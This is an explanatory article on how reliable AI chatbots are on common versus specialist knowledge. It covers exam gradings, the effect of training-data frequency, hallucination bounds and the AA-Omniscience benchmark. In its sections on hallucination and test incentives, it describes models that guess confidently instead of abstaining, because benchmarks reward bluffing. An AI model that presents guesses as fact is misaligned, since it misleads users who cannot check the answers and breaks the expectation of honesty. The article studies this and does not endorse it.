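# The "B+ student" picture of AI chatbots: how reliable they are on common knowledge and in specialist fields

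## What the "B+ student" picture claims

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will answer questions in almost any field. Many people who use them at work report the impression that the chatbot knows a fair amount about everything but makes mistakes in the one field they know well. The "B+ student" picture describes this impression by likening the chatbot to a good student who has done the reading for every course but has never practised in any of the fields. The phrase has no known author, and people use it to make several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

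### How a chat model answers

Developers build a chat model, the software behind these products, in two stages. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, throughout a large body of text called the pretraining data. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the numbers to make the true continuation more probable, which eventually produces a large language model. They then train this model further to answer users instead of merely continuing their text. The model learns facts about kidney disease or Roman law during pretraining because they make the next word easier to predict. It has no sources to consult while making these predictions. As an interviewee told The Washington Times (2023), "it doesn’t have a source it’s referring to".

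In closed-book answering, a model uses only what it has learned, so it can miss material absent from its training data. In spring 2025, law professors at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to o3, an OpenAI model. Its lowest grade was a B, in administrative law. According to TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025), the likely reason was that o3's training data did not include Loper Bright, the decision in which the US Supreme Court overruled Chevron, a precedent central to the subject.

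The usual remedy is retrieval: software finds documents, on the web or in a firm's own files, and gives them to the model to answer from. This can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't guarantee a good answer. On one Maryland exam o3 did slightly worse when the professor also supplied 70,000 words of class notes, though that is a single data point. Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, put ChatGPT through a whole undergraduate course in control engineering. They gave it all the course material it needed, and it still used terms that had never come up in the course, as Puthumanaillam said in ConsumerAffairs' *Can ChatGPT pass your college class?*

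The Chevron case also helps define some terms. Suppose a user asks how American courts review a federal agency's reading of a statute. A model that presents Chevron as current law has produced a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. If it describes the doctrine's history accurately but never mentions that the Court overruled it, that is an omission, the absence of a true and important point. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a reader can check every sentence in the answer and find nothing wrong. A reply that the model does not know the current rule is an abstention. Calibration is the match between how sure a model or person is and how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model that is 80 percent sure of each of a hundred answers gets about eighty of them right.

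### Where the school grades come from

The comparison with students caught on when teachers began giving chat models their own exams. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, it earned a C+ on four law school exams in Minnesota, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Gets C+ Grade On Four Minnesota Law School Exams* (2023), and a B to B- on an MBA exam at Wharton. A physicist who tried it on questions from undergraduate to expert level was less impressed. Freethink's *ChatGPT answers physics questions like a confused C student* describes a model that could state facts without explaining them, and that padded its answers like a student trying to get partial credit. These models are no longer current, and neither is GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March and which soon took several more exams.

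Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT 31 points out of 100, a D, on a labour economics midterm. He then bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five of six such exams by January 2029. When GPT-4 came out, Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, gave its answers to the same exam 66 points. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave a separate attempt 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. GPT-4 might have seen the exam in training, since Caplan had posted about it, so he then tried the midterm from a brand-new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports 74 points out of 90, the top score in that class.

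Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, tested GPT-4 on the 2019 final from an honours course in quantum information. To Aaronson's knowledge, the exam had never appeared online. Aaronson reported in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!* that the model scored 69 out of 100, against a class average of 74.4. It did best on true/false and conceptual questions, including the sort that students found hardest. It did worst on calculations, where it often picked the right method but made mistakes in the working.

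Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester took nine questions from recent finals in a second-year economics course. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 90, and the older ChatGPT scored zero, according to The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023). In one question, 100 identical people queue each day for price-controlled raspberries, and the government gives them free coffee that costs a dollar a cup but is worth only 75 cents to them. GPT-4 subtracted the coffee's value from its cost and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer is $100, because the free coffee lengthens the queue until the extra waiting cancels the coffee's entire value to the people in it, so nobody gains from the dollar spent on each cup.

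Within a few weeks, GPT-4 earned an A, a B and about 4 percent on undergraduate exams, and both the A and the 4 percent were in economics. Much of that gap comes from the type of question. On Caplan's first exam, GPT-4 got full marks for reporting what Paul Krugman and Landsburg had argued in print, but 3 out of 10 for working out whether a licensing rule would raise mechanics' wages. Landsburg's exam had hardly any questions that asked students to report what someone had argued.

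The letter grade also depends on the scale. An A began at 60 on Caplan's midterm, while a 69 on Aaronson's exam was a B. Researchers at Washington State University asked free versions of ChatGPT whether published research had upheld each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. The 2025 version was right 80 percent of the time. The university's *AI gets a D* converts that to a low D because guessing would yield 50 percent, and 80 is only 60 percent of the way from 50 to a perfect score. Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted 82.24 percent as a B in the engineering course.

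Grades also depend on chance and on the marker. When asked whether evidence of severe credit market imperfections should make a selfish person keener to stay in education, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and "false" in Caplan's. Aaronson's teaching assistant gave full marks to a wrong calculation, and the total stood at 73 until readers of the blog caught the mistake. Landsburg's answer key had a wrong monopoly price. The gradings still have some value, but a letter grade from one exam is weak evidence about anything except that exam.

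Later grades are mostly higher. At Maryland, GPT-4-turbo had earned between B+ and D, and o3 earned between A+ and B. In spring 2026 GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's latest model, got two A+s, one B+ and otherwise grades in the A range, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The Maryland professors think this may be a plateau, but acknowledge that eight exams are a noisy sample. An economics course at Brown University provides indirect evidence. Roberto Serrano's class averaged 96 percent on a take-home exam, far above the usual 65 to 80, and he found that ChatGPT gave nearly identical answers. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent when a Brown professor made* reports that the average on a supervised final was 48.6 percent. If Serrano is right to suspect cheating, the 96 percent is roughly ChatGPT's own mark.

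A letter grade also misleads by implying that a chat model's abilities follow the human pattern. An employer who hires a B student in quantum computing can assume that the student can do simple algebra, because people learn algebra first. The same assumption isn't safe for chat models. GPT-4 correctly marked a statement about the Bell inequality as true, but justified it by explaining the no-cloning theorem, which is a different result. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* asks why systems that beat people on advanced mathematics sometimes fail elementary-school problems, or fail a question in one wording and answer it perfectly in another. *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls human strengths and weaknesses "a poor guide" to what an AI will find hard.

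### Four claims

It is more useful to drop the letter and ask what people who hold the picture actually believe. In what follows a specialist is a person who works in a field and can judge an answer in it without looking it up, and an everyday user is someone asking about a field in which they are not a specialist. The picture then comes to four claims:

1. Answers on common material are mostly right.
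2. Accuracy falls as questions become more specialised.
3. Only specialists notice the errors.
4. Breadth is nevertheless enough for everyday use.

The claim about common material had some early support. In Nautilus' *What Does ChatGPT Know About Science?*, a physicist found GPT-3.5 reliable on general questions about well-known physics but unable to carry out detailed calculations for a specific case. *Who believes more myths about humans* compared an early ChatGPT with students on popular misconceptions, and the model repeated far fewer. For instance, it rejected the idea that subliminal messages sell products, which 83 percent of the seniors believed. But it endorsed the myth of learning styles, as did 95 percent of the students and the top Google result. This suggests that where the common written account is wrong, a model that learned from it may well be wrong in the same way. An economist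 on Econlib made this complaint about o1, a later OpenAI model, which had said, as many textbooks do, that the velocity of money used to be stable.

The claim that chatbots are less accurate on specialised questions is easily confused with the claim about who notices their errors. If a model got one answer in ten wrong in every field and at every level of difficulty, an accountant would catch its errors in accounting but miss those in botany, and a botanist would do the reverse. Both would report that the model was well informed in general but made mistakes in their own subject. Nearly everyone could have this impression even if accuracy did not fall with specialisation, so widespread agreement can't show whether it does. To find out, someone has to compare the model's accuracy on easy and hard questions in the same field.

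Specialists may also judge models more harshly as the models improve. *The Bias Still Making Some Experts Underestimate LLMs*, a 2026 post by a software engineer, opens with a writing teacher who is mildly kind about eight weak students and full of complaints about the best one. The engineer noticed a similar pattern with models, which failed in fewer areas over time while their remaining failures became more maddening. This is one person's account, but it is a reason not to treat the volume of complaints as an error rate.

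"Specialised" also needs a standard of comparison. *Of Monsters, Men, and Lawyers* (2026) warns that critics who demand the work of a 99th-percentile expert will be surprised when average experts love the tools. In *AI Performs Good Enough*, Grawitch (2026) discusses a 2025 study in which AI diagnosed about as well as doctors still in training and considerably worse than expert physicians. Whether this supports the picture depends on which of these groups AI is compared with.

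The claim that broad knowledge is enough for everyday use is partly a judgement about stakes, since the same error rate may be fine for choosing a houseplant and unacceptable for choosing a dose of medicine. The claim is also harder to support if, as the picture also claims, only specialists notice the errors, because everyday users' satisfaction is then poor evidence that the answers were good enough. Someone has to check what happened after users acted on the answers.

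### Three meanings of "depth"

Specialists who say that a model lacks depth may mean different things. Sometimes they mean that it lacks rare facts, such as the holding of a little-cited case or a side effect of a seldom-used drug. These facts belong to the long tail, the many facts that each appear only rarely in the pretraining data. Such a gap is comparatively easy to test for because the question has a definite answer. Retrieval can often supply the missing fact if it is written down somewhere.

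Depth can also mean judgement about what matters in a case and what is still in dispute. In March 2024 the economist Alex Tabarrok put some of Landsburg's questions to Claude 3 Opus, then one of the leading models. One question asked whether a buyer who wants to save society's resources should choose an apple from a competitive industry or a pear from a monopolist, if the prices are equal and the buyer likes both fruits equally. Claude explained that competition is efficient and monopoly wasteful, and recommended the apple. But a competitive price equals the cost of producing one more fruit, while a monopolist charges more than that cost. At equal prices the pear therefore took fewer resources to grow, so the buyer should choose it. "Everything it says is correct and yet Claude gets the answer wrong", Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics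 Exam* (2024). Claude was not missing any fact that would have helped, and it reached the right answer after several rounds of questioning, but Tabarrok noted that this is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer. He still thought textbook answers could be very valuable, especially in fields with long and varied textbooks, and named medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and coding as ideal tasks for such models.

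The hypotheses test at Washington State University measured another kind of judgement, the ability to weigh evidence. ChatGPT correctly judged false only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that research had failed to uphold. That figure and its overall accuracy together imply that research had upheld at least seven in ten of the hypotheses, so answering "true" every time would have scored at least 70 percent. On that reading, the model showed very little ability to tell a well-supported finding from a merely plausible one, and even the low D overstated its ability.

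The remaining meaning is tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners have but have not written down. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay on a Northeastern University site, gives the example of invoice coding, the assignment of each bill to the right account. The knowledge that decides the hard cases almost never appears on the invoice or in public training data, even though the work looks like data entry. Neither a bigger pretraining corpus nor a search engine helps unless someone first writes the know-how down. Exams don't measure it either, because a professor can only set questions that have a written answer to mark against. Even if a model earned an A+ in every course at Maryland, it would still be unclear how it would do in the first month at a law firm.

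## Theory: why common facts are learned better than rare ones

One explanation for the B+ pattern is that models learn a fact better the more often it appears in the pretraining data. The common material of every field is repeated thousands of times, while many of the details that specialists work with appear rarely. Another is that some of what specialists know was never written down. The first explanation has much better evidence, at least for simple facts about people, places and works, because researchers can count the documents that mention a fact and even remove them from the training data.

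### From training text to recall

Pretraining on a passage that states a fact adjusts the model so that the wording of that fact becomes slightly more probable. The next batches of text are about other things, and their adjustments partly undo the earlier one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed training on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, that could not have been in its earlier training data. Some passages appeared ten times at intervals of 100 training steps, some ten times in different words, and some only once. They then tracked the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of test sentences.

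The probability jumped after each encounter and then sank again. If the next encounter came soon enough, the gains added up. Forgetting slowed with time, so each time the interval since the last encounter doubled, the model lost roughly the same fraction of the gain. Exact repeats gave bigger jumps than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. A model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) gained more per encounter than one with a billion. A model gained no more per encounter late in its training than it did earlier.

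If the forgetting curve continues as it began, a model eventually loses everything it gained from a mention of a fact. Chang and colleagues call the interval before this happens the learnability threshold. They suggest that a model will never learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than this, however long training lasts. This is a hypothesis extrapolated from the curve, and they expect the real threshold to vary between kinds of fact.

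When a user later asks about the fact, the right answer has to be more probable than the wrong ones. If the fact is rare, a wrong answer can be more probable even if the model has learned something about the fact. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a test of how accuracy varies with popularity, includes an example. GPT-4 was asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The right answer was Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a much better-known novel with the same title.

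### Counting the documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, looked for the effect in trained models. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. They used software that recognises names to do this across 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks.

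BLOOM-176B, the largest open model tested, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained some ten relevant documents, and over 55 percent when it contained ten thousand. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points. The document counts are rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 "relevant" documents, only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may mean three or four useful ones.

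This correlation could arise simply because questions about obscure things are harder. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which counts against that explanation, although reading an answer is a different task from recalling one. As a stronger check, the researchers took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30 percent of the corpus), and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

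On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose slowly with model size, in a straight line against its logarithm. If that line continued, a BLOOM model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match human accuracy, several million times as many as the real one has. (The figure in the paper's introduction is a quadrillion.) This extrapolation goes far beyond the 2022 models it is based on, so it shows only that increasing size alone was an expensive way to improve accuracy on rare facts.

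*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same gap in small models, using software that also catches indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. Its billion-parameter model, trained only on Wikipedia, correctly answered 7.4 percent of a set of factual questions, but 66 percent of those whose subject and answer often appear together. OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 13.9 percent on the full set and 74 percent on the frequently paired ones.

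*Head-to-Tail* covers larger models and more subjects. Sun and colleagues wrote about 18,000 questions from databases of films, books, academic research and general knowledge. They ranked the entries by popularity, using measures such as the number of votes a film had received, and divided them into a head, a torso and a tail that each account for a third of the total popularity. The tail contains most entries, including over 99.9 percent of film titles. GPT-4 answered 40.3 percent of head questions correctly, 33.4 percent of torso questions and 19.0 percent of tail questions. For films, its accuracy fell from 59.3 percent in the head to 10.9 percent in the tail. Its accuracy on academic questions was low throughout, at 15.8 percent even for the head. Models released since then do much better on knowledge tests, so these figures are useful for showing how accuracy falls as facts become less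 popular, but not for judging how accurate current models are.

These experiments mostly test trivia, and being rare in the training data is different from being specialised. Thousands of web pages explain how the kidney filters blood, while the opening hours of a village library may appear on only one. The frequency account therefore predicts errors in the thinly documented parts of a field, which are not necessarily the difficult parts. Some evidence from professional fields supports this. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, cites a study in which open models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. The survey also reports that models can do well on bar exam questions and still invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts.

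### A floor under the errors

Better engineering might fix a model's forgetting and limited size. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would still state falsehoods if it had neither problem and its training data contained no errors. Their answer applies only to base models (those that have had just pretraining) and to arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday.

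Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two obscure people get one each. Two of the ten statements, or 20 percent, therefore report a fact that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate uses this percentage as the chance that the next statement from the same source will report a fact that is not in the training set. The estimate is unreliable with only ten statements but very accurate with millions. The intuition is that a source that has produced many facts only once probably has many more that it has not yet produced.

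A well-calibrated predictor must therefore reserve about 20 percent of its probability for statements that were not in its training data. If it reserved less, new statements would turn up more often than it predicted. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. So when the model generates text from its own probabilities, nearly all of that 20 percent is false. This happens even if the model has memorised both obscure birthdays perfectly. The facts that appear once matter because their number indicates how many others the model has never seen.

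To turn this into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, stated correctly. They also assume that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true, or which of them people make most often. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 3R/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

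Here S is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training documents, n. M is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is the ratio of true statements to false ones among all plausible statements of that kind.

For example, a training set might have a million documents and 200,000 facts that appear only once, so S is 0.2. With a million falsehoods for every truth and δ = 0.01, for 99 percent confidence, the third term is 0.0003 and the last is about 0.006. A perfectly calibrated model must then produce falsehoods at least 19 percent of the time. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum drops to about 4 percent, so a model can get below 19 percent by predicting text less accurately.

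The bound depends heavily on the assumption of total ignorance about unseen statements. If some unseen facts may be much more common than others, the theorem multiplies the third term by n. In the example, that turns 0.0003 into 300, which makes the bound uninformative. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, makes the general point that such a bound becomes uninformative once the corpus passes a certain size. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They found that hallucination depends on the share of once-only facts and on miscalibration, but the strength of each effect varied so much between models and datasets that they decided against treating the formula as an equation.

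There is also no floor of this kind for facts that appear more than once, or for facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala note that most published papers are mentioned in several places, such as their authors' websites. Invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, therefore need another explanation. They suggest limited model capacity as one possibility.

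Their first version did not include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds both. Its proof uses the fact that any text generator can also judge statements, if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that the generator's error rate is at least about twice the judge's, after small corrections. With arbitrary facts that were absent from the training data, the judge can do little better than chance, so the generator must often be wrong. For birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates, the new bound gives a minimum error rate of about 18 percent if there are 100 million training examples, S is 0.2 and the model is well calibrated.

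Base models tend to be well calibrated because pretraining rewards accurate probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions until OpenAI's further training made it less so. But people use chat models, and it is not mathematically inevitable that a chat model hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

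### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers haven't trained the guessing away because of how models are tested. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30 percent sure of a date would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting that it doesn't know. Guessing never lowers the score under this rule, however unsure the model is, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to train a model that always answers. Students face the same incentive in most exams, but bluffing has bad consequences for them outside school.

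*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, used a graded scale on which "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The paper proposes that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, so a model that is 80 percent sure expects to lose a point by answering, while one that is 95 percent sure expects to gain half a point. Some national exams, such as India's engineering entrance test, already penalise wrong answers.

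This argument about incentives does not show how much of today's hallucination the tests have caused. There is good evidence, though, that whether a model abstains depends on more than what it knows. Sun and colleagues told every model to answer "unsure" if it was not confident. LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta, hardly ever answered "unsure" and got 80 percent of the questions wrong. GPT-4 got about 20 percent wrong and declined to answer roughly half.

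Abstention also affects how much worse a model appears to be on rare facts. GPT-4's accuracy fell by more than half from head to tail, but much of that fall came from questions it declined. Among the questions it did answer, accuracy fell from 63 percent for the head to 54 percent for the tail, so a user who saw only those answers would notice a fairly modest decline. If a model always guessed, its lack of knowledge about rare facts would appear entirely as errors.

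### Errors on familiar subjects

Some errors about famous subjects come from strong associations rather than incomplete learning. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model makes this error because Obama and Chicago appear together so often in its training data.

To find such cases, the researchers gave two small open models about 12,000 sentences to complete. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name inside the network and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If a wrong answer depended heavily on the name, they classed it as driven by association. In one of the models, these errors made up 1 percent of answers about the least popular subjects and 14 percent of answers about the most popular. The total error rate still fell as popularity rose,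 from 95 to 48 percent, so the frequency account holds for overall accuracy but not for every kind of error.

Errors of association are also harder to catch. Software that reads a model's internal signals could detect other errors fairly well, but it did little better than chance on these, because inside the network they look like genuine recall. A model trained to decline questions it would get wrong learned to decline 82 percent of those that led to ordinary errors, but only 33 percent of those that led to errors of association. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to warn users by flagging obscure topics.

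A model can also fail to produce a fact it has learned. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7B-chat for the same facts in different words. It could complete a sentence about the expertise of Isaac Barrow, a seventeenth-century mathematician, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. They sorted 200 failures by type (a wrong name, an irrelevant reply or a statement of uncertainty) and found no link between the type and the subject's popularity. Failures to retrieve a known fact were only weakly associated with lower popularity. Larger models may be more consistent than the small ones tested, but one wrong answer is still poor evidence that a model never learned the fact.

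### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case that expertise goes beyond what experts can state, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had earlier used the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on speed and angle of lean. Hardly any cyclist can state this rule, and learning it from a book does not teach anyone to ride.

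The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar when he studied British physics laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser in the early 1970s. The design was in print, but no group got a laser working from published sources alone. The groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

Collins and Robert Evans later divided expertise into two kinds. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, while interactional expertise is the ability to talk about it as practitioners do without being able to do it. Collins, who had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, became the test case. In 2006 nine of these physicists compared Collins's written answers to questions about the field with a real colleague's. Seven could not tell which was which, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

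Collins and Evans hold that people acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, and that reading the literature is not enough. Collins's example is a late paper by Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection. It looked respectable in print, but physicists in the field ignored it, which an outsider who read only the journals could not know. By this standard, chat models may lack interactional expertise as well as the contributory kind. However, their training text includes a good deal of informal talk, from forums for instance, so how much of what practitioners know reaches them is an empirical question.

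Badhe and colleagues treat tacit knowledge as part of the long tail, in effect as know-how with very few documents. On that view, a fact with no documents is just the extreme case of a rare one, so the argument from unwritten knowledge adds nothing new. But the two accounts lead to different predictions about heavily documented fields. Under the frequency account, a model should be reliable in them. If unwritten know-how also matters, the model should still fail at some of their routine work, such as invoice coding in accounting.

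The two accounts also imply different remedies. A search engine can supply a rare fact, but it would find Weber's paper without finding physicists' low opinion of it, which might make the answer worse. The test with Collins adds to the doubts about exams, since most of the specialist judges could not tell who the physicist was. The frequency account gives no reason to expect a model to match specialists on written tests and still fall short at the job.

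A chatbot's mistake in a specialist field can't settle this, because either account could explain it. A better test would be to give the model every relevant document for a task it does badly and see whether it then does the task well. If it improves only after practitioners explain how they decide, the knowledge it lacked had not been written down.

### What would break the prediction

Retrieval is the most direct challenge to the frequency account, because the model no longer has to recall the fact. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer to each question. Accuracy rose steeply, most of all for rare facts, and the usual pattern reversed, with models doing better on questions that had fewer relevant documents in the training data. A simple keyword search that added the three best-matching paragraphs also helped at every level of rarity, though it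 was slightly worse at finding rare material. Specialists who grade answers in their own fields have also seen gains from curated documents. But when a search finds nothing useful, a scoring rule that gives no credit for abstaining still favours a guess.

Training on specialist data would address the cause of the problem. Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from a fivefold increase in web text, and the large public corpora tend to cover the same facts well. Case files or maintenance logs would add text about the facts that the web rarely mentions. The deletion experiment suggests that this should work, since removing documents lowered accuracy. The work on forgetting suggests that training should repeat each fact at short intervals. Developers can also pay practitioners to write down how they make decisions, though if Polanyi was right, practitioners will be unable to put some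 of what they know into words.

The most serious challenge to both accounts comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so the solution doesn't need to appear in any document. The theory allows for this, since Kalai and Vempala found no statistical floor on errors about facts that follow from rules. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the chat model DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten separate trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason by reinforcement learning, went through the word letter by letter and found one.

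Reinforcement learning also resembles practice, so a model might pick up know-how that no human has written down. AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems in 2026 have already shown that language models' architecture does not put scientific breakthroughs out of reach, as *Mean Articulation Machines* concludes. *Mean Articulation Machines* presents a strong form of the frequency account, in which language models express the centre of gravity of what people have written. Mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check a proof. It is much harder to score a treatment plan whose effects take months to appear, or a negotiation that happens only once. Practice also can't teach a model an obscure person's birthday, because no one can work out a birthday by reasoning. If the checker gives no credit for "I don't know", the model will learn to guess a date.

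## Tests with an answer key: how much specialist knowledge models hold

The theory predicts gaps wherever a field is thinly documented, but not how large they are in a current model. Researchers estimate their size with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. The most direct kind asks a model thousands of short specialist questions without letting it look anything up.

### AA-Omniscience

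Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released such a benchmark in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. The company tried them on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard enough. Every question has one short, exact answer. Sample questions cover the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton (24.8) and the county that contained the 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas case (Faulkner).

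The model answers closed-book, and its instructions say that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A second model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the scores are:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

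The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so it measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the fact. It is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. The index runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer loses a point, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 percent sure.

In the first results, GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting answered 39 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. This means it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the other 61 percent, or about 49 percent of all questions, so its index was about −10 (39 minus 49). Claude 4.1 Opus, an Anthropic model, answered only 36 percent correctly but had the highest index, 4.8. This implies that it answered about 31 percent wrongly and abstained or gave partial answers on the remaining third. The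 launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports a hallucination rate of 48 percent for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is consistent with these figures.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a cheaper model, got only 16 percent of the questions right but scored higher than GPT-5 on the index because it gave wrong answers to only about 22 percent. Three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have placed fourth.

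Scores rose fast over the following year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57 percent. By August, Claude Fable 5 led its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard on both measures, and on 5 September Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra narrowly ahead on the index.

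| Date | Version | Highest index | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 (launch) | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% |
| 18 August 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% |
| 5 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

The last row uses a different set of questions, from version 1.1, released in October 2026, when the company cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The company warns against comparing scores directly across versions, but the effect on most models was small. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that they scored two points lower on average, although Claude Fable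 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. Most of the rise since launch came on version 1, where the top index went from 4.8 to 44 in under ten months.

The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11 percent. That rate and the model's index of 54 imply that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and 5 percent wrong, and mostly abstained on the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 got more right, 68 percent, but its index of 46 implies that it also got 22 percent wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, this means that about 93 percent of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gave were correct, compared with about 76 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. A year earlier, on the old questions, 44 percent of GPT-5's answers were correct.

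This matters for the B+ picture because people usually complain about chatbots' errors. A specialist who tried GPT-5 on questions like these would have got more wrong answers than right ones. They would now find few errors in Gemini 4 Carbon's answers, but would often get no answer.

### Differences between fields

No model led in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index scores in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. A law firm and a hospital could therefore have had good reason to choose different models.

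It is harder to say which fields models know best, because Artificial Analysis publishes the domain results as colour-coded charts that rank models against one another within each domain. The charts can't show whether models know more law than medicine. According to the website Aigazine, Gemini 3 Pro scored 56 on JavaScript and 34 on Python, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50 on JavaScript and 56 on Python. Gemini 3 Pro's index for the whole benchmark was 13. The frequency account would predict high scores on both languages because they have extensive public documentation, but the programming questions may also be easier than the rest.

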